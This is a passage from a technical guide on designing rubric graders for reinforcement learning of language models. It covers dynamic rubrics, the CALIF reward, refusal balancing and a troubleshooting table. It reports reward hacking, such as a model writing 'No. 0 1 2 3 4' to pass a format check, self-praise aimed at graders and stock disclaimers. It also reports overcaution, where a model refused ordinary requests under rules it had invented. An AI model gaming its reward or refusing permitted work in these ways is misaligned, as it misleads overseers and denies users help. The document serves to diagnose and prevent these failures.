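This repair works only for tricks that someone has noticed. It also adds a proposition that describes a fault, so the policy gains whenever the grader misses a new form of self-praise. A cancelling criterion also needs a low false-positive rate, because each false positive removes the reward for a good response.

### Rubrics that change during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a way to find new problems as they arise. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight responses from the current policy and eight from an earlier version of it. Another model, o3-mini, compared the responses in pairs, listed differences that the rubric didn't cover, and turned these into new weighted criteria. This added about eight criteria per prompt after duplicates were removed. Some addressed padding, such as one against listing more than the question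 needs.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the changing rubrics beat fixed human-written ones on every test. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares responses in pairs, rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, and accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Adjusting for response length shrank the AlpacaEval gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of it may reflect longer answers. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric gave mixed results and did worse than the changing rubrics on every measure.

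The researchers also prove an upper limit on the error in the policy's updates, proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the verdicts on the existing criteria are correct, so the limit doesn't account for grading errors. Adding criteria may even introduce more grading errors, because nobody has tested the grader on the new ones.

The method also requires more sampling and eight extra comparisons per prompt at each step. Because the reward keeps changing, the reward curve no longer measures progress, so the developer has to set aside a fixed rubric to measure it, as the researchers did.

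### Pairing form with substance

A proposition about form is safest when paired with one about substance. Programs that check instructions show what happens when only form is graded, because their verdicts are almost always right. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that required the response to contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation when the request lacked this condition, but when it was included, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check.

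Training on such checks makes this worse. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well the responses answered the request. Their own method, CALIF, adds a measure of substance that needs no second grader. It asks how probable the response would be, per token, if the starting model had seen only the request and not the conditions. With ℓ for that average log-probability and *v* for the share of conditions met, the reward is

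$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The lower limit ℓ₀ comes from the starting model's response to the request with its conditions, and the upper limit ℓ₁ comes from its response to the request alone. The upper limit is necessary because the policy learned to repeat phrases when probability was rewarded without one. The table shows averages over the five configurations.

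| | Conditions met | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Trained on the checks alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but lost more than half of the gain in conditions met. Part of that loss was intended, because some of the larger gain had come from responses that barely answered the request.

CALIF probably wouldn't stop boilerplate disclaimers, since a starting model already assigns them high probability. For disclaimers, the second proposition has to address the content. Shan and Shao give the example of a medical criterion that requires the response to advise the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. Criteria of this kind carried 8.4% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, and one stock sentence can satisfy many of them. The second proposition could require the response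 to name the symptom or risk in this user's message that makes a consultation necessary. Likewise, "states that it can't help" needs to be paired with "withholds the requested content", and "expresses uncertainty" with "says which claim is uncertain and why".

The grader should give credit for a pair of propositions only when both hold. If it credits each one separately, a policy can satisfy the easier one on every prompt and ignore the other.

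### Balancing requests that deserve refusal with those that don't

How well a refusal rubric works also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a policy scores 1 each time it correctly chooses between refusing and helping, and 0 otherwise. If 80% of the training prompts are dangerous, a policy that refuses everything averages 0.8. With an even mix it averages only 0.5, so it has to learn to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones to score well. The harmless prompts should include some that sound dangerous, since a policy can use keywords to recognize the obviously harmless ones.

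Balancing prompts that should be refused with prompts that should be answered works only if the grader recognises wrongful refusals. If it marks 40% of refusals of harmless requests as helpful, a model that always refuses earns 0.7 on average, even when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Liu and colleagues' model is the extreme case. It trained on a broad range of ordinary instructions, many of which deserved an answer, but it still learned to refuse them because the grader accepted policies the model had invented.

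To guard against that failure, the developer should decide in advance whether each prompt calls for a refusal and store the decision with the prompt, as in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, where the type of request determines which rules apply. The grader then only has to decide whether the response refuses, and nothing the policy writes can change whether a refusal was called for. No experiment has yet varied the mix of prompts that do and don't call for a refusal while training against a proposition grader, so the developer will need to tune the proportion on a separate set containing both.

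### From symptom to first repair

The table starts with what a developer is likely to notice. The first repair is the easiest one that addresses the likely cause, and developers should confirm that cause on a few dozen responses before retraining.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labellers disagree about the credited responses | The proposition is too loose | Write a ruling and relabel the gold set |
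| Wrongly credited responses share a phrase or format | A systematic false positive | Add such cases to the gold set, then fine-tune or replace the grader |
| Responses meet one half of a two-part proposition | The grader overlooks a missing part | Split the proposition and multiply the verdicts |
| The grader credits statements that the response never makes | The grader infers them from context | Require a quotation and check it with a program |
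| Responses claim to satisfy the rubric | The grader treats claims as evidence | Add a criterion against self-assessment that cancels the reward |
| The reference score falls while answers turn into templates | Generic criteria reward the same shortcut on many prompts | Return to the best checkpoint, then retrain with 30–50% dropout |
| Verdicts are correct, but judges without the rubric prefer the original model | The rubric rewards additions and barely penalises errors | Add criteria for correctness and relevance, and give them enough weight to outweigh extra claims |
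| The same disclaimer appears in every answer | A proposition tests form alone | Pair it with one about substance and require both |
| The policy refuses harmless requests | Too few harmless prompts, or a grader that accepts wrongful refusals | Test the grader on refusals of harmless requests, then rebalance the prompts |
| The policy abstains on almost everything | Abstaining pays too well, or the grader rejects correct answers | Compare the policy's accuracy with the break-even point, then correct the reward or the grader |
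| Both graders' scores rise, but readers find the answers poor | The graders share an error | Stop the run and rely on human labels until a grader can detect the trick |
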